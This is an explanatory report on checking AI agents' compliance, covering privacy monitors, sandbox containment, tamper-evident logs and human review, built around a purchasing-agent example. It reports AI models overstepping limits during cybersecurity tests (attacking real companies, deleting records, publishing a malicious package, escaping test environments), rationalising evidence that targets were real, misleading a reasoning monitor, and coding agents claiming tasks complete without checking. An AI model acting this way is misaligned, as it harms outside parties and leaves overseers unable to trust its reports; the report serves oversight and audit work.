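All four rules are safety properties, because once an event breaks one, no later event can repair it. The rules on consent and erasure depend on earlier events, and the other two depend on the purpose of each event, so a filter that only looks for personal data in single messages can't fully check any of them. Consent counts only if the application's own consent form recorded it. If a user writes "I already agreed to marketing yesterday", the monitor treats this as ordinary text, so neither the user nor the model can establish consent by claiming it.

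The team tested C-Trace on four agents: a shop assistant, an airline service agent, an agent for medical records and a bank's agent for new customers. All four ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, and the team set them up never to refuse a request, so that any protection would come from the monitor. Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues, 100 for each rule. A program generated half of these by varying a few basic requests. The other half opened with prompts copied from published collections of attacks.

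Without a monitor, the shop and bank agents broke the consent rule in all 100 of the dialogues designed to make them break it. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data, let through 98% of these attacks on the shop agent and all of those on the bank agent, because it checks each message separately and can't detect whether anyone consented earlier.

With exact labels, C-Trace let no violations through and raised no false alarms in the 100 harmless dialogues for each agent. Kahani and colleagues point out that the first result holds by construction, since a monitor with perfect labels catches every violation that appears in the trace. That result confirms that they programmed the rules correctly, but it is little guide to how well C-Trace would work in use.

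The next test therefore gave each label a fixed chance of disappearing before the monitor saw it. The table shows the share of violations that then got past the monitor, as a range from the best to the worst of the four agents. It covers only dialogues in which the unmonitored agent committed a violation.

| Rule | 10% of labels dropped | 25% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 5–10% | 12–28% | 37–53% |
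| Purpose limitation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Data minimisation | 2–3% | 8–24% | 20–45% |
| Erasure | 0–12% | 12–33% | 16–60% |

The rule on purposes wasn't affected because it uses the purpose of each tool call, which the test left intact, rather than data labels. The opposite error, labels for data that isn't there, caused false alarms in up to 16% of harmless dialogues at a 10% error rate and in up to 54% at 50%.

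Real labelling errors could be worse than these random ones. C-Trace finds personal data by matching patterns in text. If no pattern covers the format of a country's identity numbers, the monitor will miss those numbers every time, and an attacker who notices the gap can exploit it repeatedly. Kahani and colleagues recommend blocking an action when its labels are uncertain, which brings back the trade-off between missed violations and false blocks.

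A fixed procedure, separate from the monitor, decided which dialogues in the test contained a violation. The team compared its verdicts with those of an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini given the text of the GDPR articles. Over 251 violations, the verdicts matched in 88% of cases. Agreement was 100% on erasure, 99% on data minimisation and 91% on purpose limitation, but only 71% on consent. Kahani and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguity about when a customer-support channel needs consent for a new use. Because the judge is a small language model, the disagreement doesn't show which verdicts were right. It does suggest that the consent rule is one of several readings of the law, so a monitor that enforces it perfectly may still not satisfy a regulator who reads the law differently.

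C-Trace's rules also exist in a second version, written in the policy language Rego, and the two versions gave identical verdicts on all 720 traces compared. An outside auditor could therefore run the Rego version on stored traces without trusting the company's own monitor, but would still depend on the company's labels.

### Rules that compare runs

A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a violation that builds up over a run. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but together they could exceed the limit. An agent running on the open model Qwen3-30B exceeded it in 22 of 60 live runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that added up the disclosures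 prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. An agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, with or without a guard. The consent rule is a safety property, but to enforce it a monitor must keep a running total, like the weekly total that would catch the purchasing agent's split orders.

A running total would not help with Pandey and colleagues' main example, though it looks similar. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting. The assistant may share when the user is free or busy but not why, though it can see the reasons. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In a second run, the free and busy times are the same, but the busy slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free, so each offer is acceptable by itself. The offers differ only because of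 the confidential reason, so someone who knew the assistant's habits could learn something about the interview from the slot it chose.

The rule therefore concerns pairs of runs. Write *D* for the part of the calendar that the assistant may use, here the free and busy times:

*for all runs t and t′: if request(t) = request(t′) and D(calendar(t)) = D(calendar(t′)), then disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′)*

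Computer scientists call a rule on sets of runs a hyperproperty. Schneider noted in 2000 that rules on the flow of information apply to sets of runs, and that a monitor of single runs cannot enforce such rules exactly.

In their proof for agents, Pandey and colleagues compare a single run with itself. Any run has the same request, calendar and disclosure as itself, so every possible run obeys the rule when considered alone. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run, so it catches no violations. The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor decides, so using a more capable model as the monitor would not remove this limit.

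In one experiment, nine language models judged an assistant's actions. When they saw the actions one at a time, eight never blocked anything in 30 trials each. The ninth blocked 3 of 30, and it also blocked 1 of 30 in a harmless version. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the violation in all 30 trials and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17, so the models could mostly recognise the violation once they had the information.

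Pandey and colleagues tested whether a real agent leaks in this way and found no leak in 80 scheduling runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but that analysis relied on a program that counted a particular word, and the slots on offer were identical. The result is reassuring, but only for one model on one task. They point out that the safety came from the model's behaviour, and that no monitor of single runs could have certified it without false alarms.

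Pandey and colleagues list three ways to detect such violations. The company can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message the assistant sends after it has read the confidential reasons. It can test the agent offline on pairs of cases that differ only in the secret. Or it can run the same comparison live, though none of the six existing guards they surveyed does this. Because a model's answers vary by chance, different answers to a single pair prove little, so the company would need many runs and a statistical test.

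This problem would arise if the purchasing agent negotiated prices. Suppose it may tell suppliers how many laptops the company wants, but not that the budget is 12,000 euros. It might never mention the figure and still reveal information about the budget by opening with higher offers when the budget is larger. A monitor that reads the agent's emails would find nothing wrong with any of them. To detect this, the company would have to repeat the negotiation with different budgets and compare the offers, so the clause against revealing the budget is test-dependent.

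Preventing this is easier than detecting it. If the model that writes to suppliers never receives the budget, its offers can't depend on it, and a tool can check from the code and configuration which files the model receives. A buyer could compare the final price with the budget before approving the order. An automatic check that rejected offers above the budget would be a poor substitute for the buyer, because the agent could work out the limit by trial and error. However, an agent that doesn't know the budget may spend a long time negotiating for laptops that the company can't afford.

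## Can a tool show that a sandbox contains the agent?

A monitor can't stop an agent from opening a file or network connection by a route the monitor doesn't cover. Companies therefore run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what any program inside it can reach, whatever the model outputs. The purchasing agent's sandbox is a container that may contact only three hosts. Other companies use "sandbox" for anything from a restricted user account to a separate computer with no network, so calling an agent sandboxed means little unless someone has checked which layers of isolation it has.

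### The layers of a sandbox

An operating system can restrict a process (a running program) by running it under an account with few rights and by limiting its requests to the kernel, the core part of the system that controls memory, files and devices. A container gives a group of processes their own view of the files, the network and other running programs, but it shares the host's kernel with every other container on the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor keeps it separate from other virtual machines on the same hardware.

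Engineers deliberately leave openings in the sandbox, because an agent that can reach nothing is useless. They allow connections to some network hosts, mount folders (make part of the host machine's file system visible inside the container) and pass in secrets such as keys and passwords.

| Layer | Settings a tool can read | What the purchasing agent should have |
|---|---|---|
| Process | User account, permitted requests to the kernel | An ordinary account, not an administrator's |
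| Container | Privileges over the host, limits on memory and processor time | No privileges over the host |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor version, attached devices | A current version, with no other company system inside |
| Network rules | Permitted hosts, and the default for all others | Three hosts, with everything else denied |
| Mounted files | Which host folders are visible, and whether the agent can change them | One read-only folder of catalogues |
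| Secrets | Which keys the container receives | The agent's own key to the order service |

The virtual machine is often the hardest layer to check. A company that rents its servers can usually read its own container settings but must rely on the provider's account of the hypervisor settings. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the separation between containers is generally not a strong security boundary by itself. The centre recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it. The purchasing agent's rule requires only a container, so the company could comply with the rule without following this advice.

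Settings that look safe separately can also be unsafe together. If the catalogue server fetches pages from suppliers' websites on request, the agent can reach the internet indirectly, even though the network rules list only the three permitted hosts. A tool that reads only the container's settings would miss this route.

### Declared settings, working settings and escape

An operator who says that a sandbox contains the agent may mean that the sandbox's settings match the declared ones, that those settings take effect, or that a capable agent could not escape. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

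A tool can check whether the sandbox's settings match the declared list by reading the live settings from the software that runs the container. Checking only the deployment files is less reliable, because somebody may have changed the settings by hand since the last release.

Whether the settings take effect is also artifact-checkable, but the tool has to produce the record itself by running an active probe. The probe is a small script that runs inside the sandbox in the agent's place and attempts things the sandbox should prevent. For the purchasing agent, it could try to connect to a company-owned server that isn't on the list, write to the read-only folder, and list every key it can find. It should also contact the three permitted hosts, because if those connections fail too, the network may be down, and the blocked connection is no evidence that the rules work. The result doesn't depend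 on the model, so the clause isn't test-dependent.

A setting works only if other software applies it, so probes catch errors that reading the configuration misses. In Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, a network policy has no effect unless the installed network software supports such policies. Without that support, Kubernetes still accepts a correct-looking policy file, but every connection remains open. Another common mistake is to restrict connections to the older type of internet address (IPv4) but not the newer type (IPv6). A reviewer would have to know about each of these problems to find it in the files, but a probe can detect both by trying to connect to each type of address.

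A probe can't try every address on the internet, however. If the rules deny all hosts by default, one blocked connection is decent evidence that the default works, but an engineer may have added an exception for a host that the probe never tried. The company therefore needs to check the rules for exceptions and run the probe to confirm that the rules are in force.

Researchers have built sets of such probes for AI work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes SandboxEval, which looks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while a test system runs untrusted code. A fixed set of probes covers only the problems its designers thought of. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite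 countermeasures, the agent identified the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A script could easily check for each of these leaks, but only after somebody had realised that the agent could find the information.

For ordinary sandbox software, assessing whether a capable agent could escape requires testing. Escape depends on flaws that may not have been discovered yet and on how good the agent is at finding them, and a tool can't determine either by reading files.

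### Anthropic's open test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), said that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's later analysis of the models' conduct, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), adds a fourth incident.

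An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Each placed a model in a fictional scenario where it had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from another machine. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

| Model | What it did | Its response to signs that the systems were real |
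|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and entered a security firm's database after the firm's scanner installed it | Mostly explained them away |
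| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | Eventually concluded that they were real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. No model had to defeat the sandbox, because the connection was open.

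A simple automatic check could have revealed at least some of these connections. Before each test, a script on the test machine tries to reach an outside server, and the test starts only if the attempt fails. This would have detected the connection in the Opus 4.7 runs, where the container had direct internet access. But Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the task, so a script run only from its starting machine might have missed the route. The script would have had to run from every machine the model could reach, with every credential available there. An alarm on any traffic to an outside address would have been a useful second check. Anthropic writes that validating all internet paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

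Comparing the settings with a declaration might have been less reliable, because the two companies apparently didn't share a clear understanding that the environment must have no internet access.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in it and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. When Anthropic examined its own sandboxes, it found further misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

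### What the transcripts added

A probe could have found an open connection within seconds, but it would not have shown what the models would do with it. Anthropic faults the models for biased reasoning, meaning they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness, meaning they were willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but didn't do so during the task.

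Anthropic also replayed the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet made it abandon its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

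These findings led Anthropic to revise its account. In July it had written that the models believed they were in a simulation, but in September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their beliefs. The models' written reasoning could also mislead software. A new monitor that reads this reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

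A purchasing agent would not necessarily do the same, because these models were instructed to attack a target and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. All of these claims depend on tests, and models may behave differently when they recognise one.

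Another incident that summer involved no configuration error. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test on 28 July. AISI had deliberately given them internet access to measure what an attacker could do with the same tools, so a probe would have confirmed that the environment worked as declared. Deciding whether to give an agent such access requires judgement. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and redesigned tests.

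### Why containment tests go out of date

To test whether an agent can escape a sandbox, a company has to let one try. Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, built a benchmark with 18 escape scenarios. In each, the team deliberately adds a known weakness to a container, puts a model inside, and asks it to read a file outside. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes it is still isolated from real systems.

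AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, published in March 2026, reported that no model had solved the hardest scenarios, which would take an experienced professional one or two hours. Within two months, Marchand and colleagues had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, which solved every scenario at least once. The team gave the newer models a much larger budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes), so the improvement is not entirely due to the model. Still, a container with one of the harder weaknesses could have passed this test in March and failed it by May without any change to its settings.

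A failed escape attempt is weak evidence of containment for other reasons too. Success rates rose with the budget, and many attempts cost only about a dollar. Marchand and colleagues warn that seeing no successful escapes at one budget doesn't rule out a vulnerability. Some models also stop before using their whole budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 92.3% of its failed attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 also succeeded less often than the older GPT-5 (27% against 50%), so a newer version isn't always more likely to escape. A useful test report would therefore give the model, the budget, the number of attempts and the date.

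The benchmark measures how well models exploit planted weaknesses, so a company that wants to assess its own sandbox has to test a copy of it. According to *AI Code Sandboxes* (June 2026), no equivalent benchmark yet covered two stronger kinds of isolation: Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, and gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel.

### What seL4 proves

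Formal verification can establish part of the claim about escape regardless of the agent's skill. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to a few essential functions such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as their specification describes. Later proofs established, for certain processors, that a program can't read or change another program's data without the authority to do so. These results cover every possible sequence of requests to the kernel, so they will still hold for more capable models.

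The proofs assume that the processor works as documented and that devices that can write directly to memory are trustworthy or restricted by other hardware. The original proof also assumed that the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code were correct. The proof about reading data does not cover timing leaks, in which one program learns something about another from how long an operation takes.

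Other assumptions concern the configuration. The proofs apply to particular processors and build settings, so a company that chooses a different option may be running a version that nobody has verified. The isolation results also assume that engineers have assigned access rights according to the intended policy. If they give two programs a shared area of memory, the kernel will correctly let them exchange data through it. A tool can compare the list of access rights with the policy, so this assumption is artifact-checkable.

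The purchasing agent's software probably needs an ordinary operating system such as Linux. The company could run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, with a separate program to handle network connections. Even if the agent took complete control of Linux, it would have no authority over the other virtual machines' memory. But the network program, which the kernel's proof doesn't cover, would control which hosts the agent could contact. A verified kernel would have made no difference in Anthropic's tests, because the models got out through connections that the configuration allowed.

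## Can logs prove what the agent did?

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but an auditor also wants to know what the agent did within those limits, and often has only the log to go by. The purchasing company could follow its six-month rule literally and still store almost empty files, so a useful logging duty needs at least six clauses.

| Clause | What a tool would read | Group |
|---|---|---|
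| Logging is on | The settings, and the entry left by a harmless trial action | Artifact-checkable |
| Every entry has the required fields | The entries and a list of fields | Artifact-checkable |
| The store keeps entries for six months | The deletion settings and the oldest entries | Artifact-checkable |
| Nobody has altered the entries | A hash chain, and a copy of its latest hash held elsewhere | Artifact-checkable |
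| No event is missing | Records that the agent's software can't write | Artifact-checkable for actions that leave such a record, otherwise judgement-dependent |
| The record explains the action | The request, the rule applied and the approval | Artifact-checkable for these facts, judgement-dependent for the model's reasons |

Checking the first clause takes more than reading the settings, because logging can be on and still miss one route. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let people reach company files without leaving a trace in the audit log. Running a trial action on each known route would catch some of these gaps. For the third clause, the deletion settings matter as much as the entries, because an agent that has run for two months has no six-month-old entries to check.

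### What an entry has to contain

A log can mention an action without recording enough to check it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry for a database call that leaves out the query and the data that came back. The paper proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the log can show neither compliance nor violation, however many other events it holds. For instance, if the purchasing agent's log leaves out vendor numbers, nobody can use it to check the rule on approved vendors.

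Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum evidence record with seven elements for any action that changes something outside the agent. For a laptop order of 7,300 euros, it might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity and authority | The agent's account, and the employee on whose behalf it acted |
| Policy and decision | The version of the approval rule, and its result: hold for a buyer |
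| State before the action | The version of the vendor list and the remaining budget |
| Proposed action | The order function, vendor number, items and total |
| Outcome of the check | The buyer's approval, or the exception that applied |
| Outside effect | The vendor's order number |
| Link to the trace | The run's identifier, and optionally proof that the gate ran |

In one variant of Koch and Wellbrock's procurement example, the agent waits for approval and stores the approval token, but doesn't record who approved the purchase or what the budget and vendor list were at the time. The purchase may be acceptable, but nobody can later show who was responsible for it. They predict that complete records will make disputes cheaper to resolve, but they haven't tested this.

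The session record that Kainan and Hershman propose has fewer required parts. A session log must have an identifier, the name and version of the software running the agent, and a timeline of at least one event, each with an identifier, type and time. A signed statement connects the sessions to an outcome, such as a code change or a support case. It must include the accountable owner, the outcome, the result, and the start and end times. In the general format, links to the session logs and the list of tools are optional.

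Kainan and Hershman want the log to be as complete as the software can make it, but even a log with only one event would have all the compulsory fields. Confirming the format therefore confirms very little about the 5,000-euro rule. It seems better for a company to start from its own rules and list the fields needed to check each one.

Those fields should include the result of each action. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined logs from 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 had no recorded success. A log that recorded only the requests would show all 3,548 edits as made.

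### A hash chain on three orders

To detect changes to old entries, engineers often use a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed size, which serves as a fingerprint. Each entry *e* in the chain has a hash *h* that depends on its own contents and on the hash before it:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)*

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function. Each entry is an amount in euros. Its hash is the remainder when 10 times the previous hash, plus the amount, is divided by 997. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

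| Entry | Calculation | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chairs, 1,200 euros | 10 × 0 + 1,200 = 1,200 | 203 |
| 2. Laptops, 7,300 euros | 10 × 203 + 7,300 = 9,330 | 357 |
| 3. Lamps, 640 euros | 10 × 357 + 640 = 4,210 | 222 |

Suppose someone changes the laptop order to 4,300 euros to hide that it was above the limit. A tool that recalculates the second hash gets 348 instead of 357. If the person also changes the stored hash to 348, the third one no longer fits, because 10 × 348 + 640 leaves 132 instead of 222. Deleting the laptop entry gives 676 for the lamps, and swapping the last two entries also changes the final hash. (The toy function is easy to cheat, since a laptop order of 6,303 euros also gives 357. Nobody knows how to find such a match for SHA-256.)

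Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can still change it without being detected. If they change the laptop order and store the new hashes, 348 and 132, every hash matches again. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. Without the lamps, the log has two entries, and their hashes, 203 and 357, are still correct. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so the hashes don't show whether the log was shortened.

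Both tricks fail if an outside party, such as the auditor, already holds the latest hash (222) and the number of entries (three). The company has to send out new copies of both regularly, because anyone able to rewrite the log can remove entries made since the last copy without detection. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its own design. If the company sends copies nightly, up to a day's orders are at risk. If it keeps every copy itself, an outsider still has to trust the company, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes.

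Computing overhead is rarely a good reason to leave out a chain. Khan and K S built one with 42,398 events from their 45 sessions, and an ordinary laptop verified it in about a third of a second. When they changed one entry in the middle, the check detected the change.

### Events that never reached the log

If the agent also ordered desks for 2,150 euros but its software didn't log the order, the three hashes would still be 203, 357 and 222, and the auditor's copy would still match. The chain protects entries only after they are written, so it can't show that the order was left out.

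*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of this using two possible histories of the same week. In the first, the agent sent only the three orders in the log. In the second, it also sent the desk order, which has no entry. A tool that reads only the agent's log receives the same data in both cases, so it must give the same answer. "Complete" would be wrong for the second history and "incomplete" would be wrong for the first, so the tool can avoid error only by reporting that it can't determine whether the log is complete. Signatures don't change this, because they are also identical in both histories.

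Numbering log entries makes some missing entries detectable. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a separate recorder with its own sequence numbers for each channel an agent uses, such as tool calls or messages to other agents. If entries 1, 2 and 4 survive, the gap shows that entry 3 is missing. But an order sent through an unmonitored channel never receives a number, so it leaves no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another chained log, lists completeness as something it does not try to guarantee.

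In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 16 agent frameworks. In all of them, only the harness, the software that runs an agent's tool calls, wrote the log. They then added a hash chain to one coding agent's harness and made the harness falsify its own records. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

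They also found a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the popular coding agent SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one similar problem left calls missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls never ran, but a company that used these records to count how often its agent attempted something forbidden could get too low a number.

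Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three language models and a human panel to find the altered copies. The model that best told altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. The panel, with three people voting on each record, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

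### Reconciling the log with outside records

Financial auditors have long had the same problem with company accounts. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, regards evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Auditors therefore reconcile the books, which means matching them item by item against somebody else's records. The purchasing agent's week could look like this, with amounts in euros:

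| Vendor's order number | Agent's log | Vendors' statements | Bank payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-118 (chairs) | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| L-407 (laptops) | 7,300 | 7,300 | 7,300 |
| None (lamps) | 640 | – | – |
| D-052 (desks) | – | 2,150 | 2,150 |

The log and the vendors' records each contain three orders, so a tool that only counted them would find nothing wrong. The tool has to look for each logged order in the vendors' records and for each of the vendors' orders in the log. The desks are in the vendors' records but not in the log, so the log is missing an order. The lamps are in the log but not in the vendors' records, perhaps because the order service failed and the log recorded only the attempt. To allow this matching, the log should include the vendor's order number with each order, as Koch and Wellbrock propose.

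The mismatch doesn't show who ordered the desks. Zhao describes a similar case, in which an agent's signed log contains three emails and the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would call that email "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. The purchasing company could avoid this uncertainty by giving the agent a key that nobody else uses and having the order service record the key used for each order.

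Proving a claim false takes much less evidence than supporting it. A single unapproved order above 5,000 euros disproves the claim that buyers approved every such order, even if half the other records are missing. To support the claim, the company needs evidence about every order. Zhao cautions that a missing approval counts as a violation only if the approval records for that period are complete. If the company lost Tuesday's approvals when it moved its database, whether a large order on Tuesday was a violation is undecidable, and the loss is a separate finding.

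Each outside record has gaps. Vendors' statements cover only the vendors the company asks. Bank entries can reveal payments to unknown vendors, but they may arrive weeks later and miss any order cancelled before payment. A network counter outside the container records connections to the order service immediately, but not what they contained, and a retry may add a connection without adding an order. Together, these records are much stronger evidence if the network rules leave the agent no other way to place orders.

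Dai and colleagues tested reconciliation on coding agents by keeping a second record, outside the harness, of messages to and from the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. In 84 runs with a model the team hadn't used before, and with matching rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 planted alterations. It found no invented content in the 84 unaltered records, though it reported genuine gaps in 15 of SWE-agent's. An attacking model that knew the rules then repeated genuine sentences from the record as if they were new events, and all 35 such attempts went undetected. A one-line fix stopped every attempt in the next round.

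They also retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from those 84 runs, and each matched the second record exactly. The provider's copies could help an outside auditor who doesn't trust the operator's systems, because the operator can't rewrite them. The runs were coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, and longer runs may be harder to reconcile.

### Instructions to log and claims to have finished

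The best evidence on telling agents to keep good logs comes from a slightly different task, in which coding agents add logging statements to the software they write. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) studied 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents in 81 public repositories. Explicit instructions about logging were rare. The team could see a task description or a file of standing instructions for 1,308 of the pull requests, and only 61 of those had any instructions about logging.

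Agents ignored logging instructions 67% of the time, according to Ouatiti and colleagues. That figure appears to come from only 15 pull requests whose task descriptions included such instructions, 10 of which did not comply. Where standing instructions asked for more logging, only 3 of 36 pull requests complied, though some agents may never have received the file containing those instructions. The paper gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as examples of the models behind these agents, and current models may well do better.

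People made 72.5% of the later changes to the agents' logging statements, but they made 99.5% of such changes in pull requests that humans had written. The first figure is therefore weak evidence for the hidden extra work that Ouatiti and colleagues attribute to using agents. Their recommendation to enforce logging with automatic checks is still sensible. As with the purchasing agent's approval rule, a tool can check the logging from the files only if it is implemented in ordinary code rather than requested in a prompt.

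A log also mixes what the agent did with what it reported doing. Khan and K S measured how often a coding agent finished without checking its work. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human message to the next, and found 893 in which the agent edited code. In each of these, they looked for any check after the last edit, such as running a test, running the changed program or opening the changed page in a browser.

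An estimated 23.4% of episodes had no such check (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%), after a correction for errors that the first author found by inspecting samples. An early version of the classifier had given 42.1%, largely because it missed informal checks. The agent marked 322 tasks on its own to-do list as completed after editing, and 186 of them (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

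These figures come from one developer using one product, so other teams could get quite different rates. They also don't show how often the code was wrong, since an unchecked edit may be correct and the classifier counted failed checks too. But a tool that treats "completed" in a log as proof of completion would be relying only on the agent's claim in more than half of those cases. When the purchasing agent says "I have ordered the chairs", the vendor's order number is evidence for that claim.

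### Personal data in the log

Fuller logs expose more about people. An employee who asks for a special chair may mention a back injury, and a complete log keeps that sentence for at least six months. Logs can also leak passwords and keys. Khan and K S found text that looked like credentials in 16 of their 45 sessions, often because the agent had repeated it in its own messages or passed it into a command.

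Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how to collect and keep evidence, and several designs try to work within that limit. Khan and K S filter each event before storing it. Their filtered log contained no credential matches and was a fifth of the original size, but it left out all message text, so nobody could use it to examine why an agent chose a particular vendor. *Agent Flight Recorder* keeps the contents encrypted and lets the operator disclose one event at a time, which suits an auditor examining a single disputed order.

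*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to delete a log entry's contents without breaking the hash chain, as removing the whole entry would. The chain covers a hash of the contents, while the encrypted contents sit in a separate field that the system can erase when the retention period ends. The remaining hash may still reveal something if the contents were easy to guess. For example, someone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match, unless the system had mixed in a secret random value before hashing.

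Zhao recommends including in the outside record only the fields that the decision rule needs. The purchasing agent's approval rule needs the total, the approval and the order number, but not the reason for buying the chair. But an investigator may later ask a question that no rule covers, such as whether the agent favoured one supplier because of something in a catalogue. The company has to decide how much text to keep for such questions, and data-protection law may require it to delete that text before the six months end.

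## Can a tool tell whether a person really reviewed the agent's work?

Outside records confirm the purchasing agent's laptop order for 7,300 euros, and the log shows that a buyer clicked "approve" at 16:58. But the company wants buyers to look at large orders to catch wrong prices and needless purchases, and they can't do that just by clicking "approve". The rule "a buyer reviews every order above 5,000 euros" breaks down into six clauses.

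| Clause | What a tool could read | Group |
|---|---|---|
| An approval gate exists | The gate's code and settings | Artifact-checkable |
| No order can bypass the gate | The permission policy, keys and network rules | Artifact-checkable |
| An authorised person approved | The login on the approval, and the list of buyers on that date | Artifact-checkable, as far as a login identifies a person |
| The buyer saw the relevant information | What the screen displayed, and which documents the buyer opened | Artifact-checkable for the display, judgement-dependent for the buyer's attention |
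| The buyer understood it | The buyer's questions and corrections | Judgement-dependent |
| The buyer was free to refuse | The reject function, and what happened after past refusals | Artifact-checkable for the function, judgement-dependent for pressure at work |

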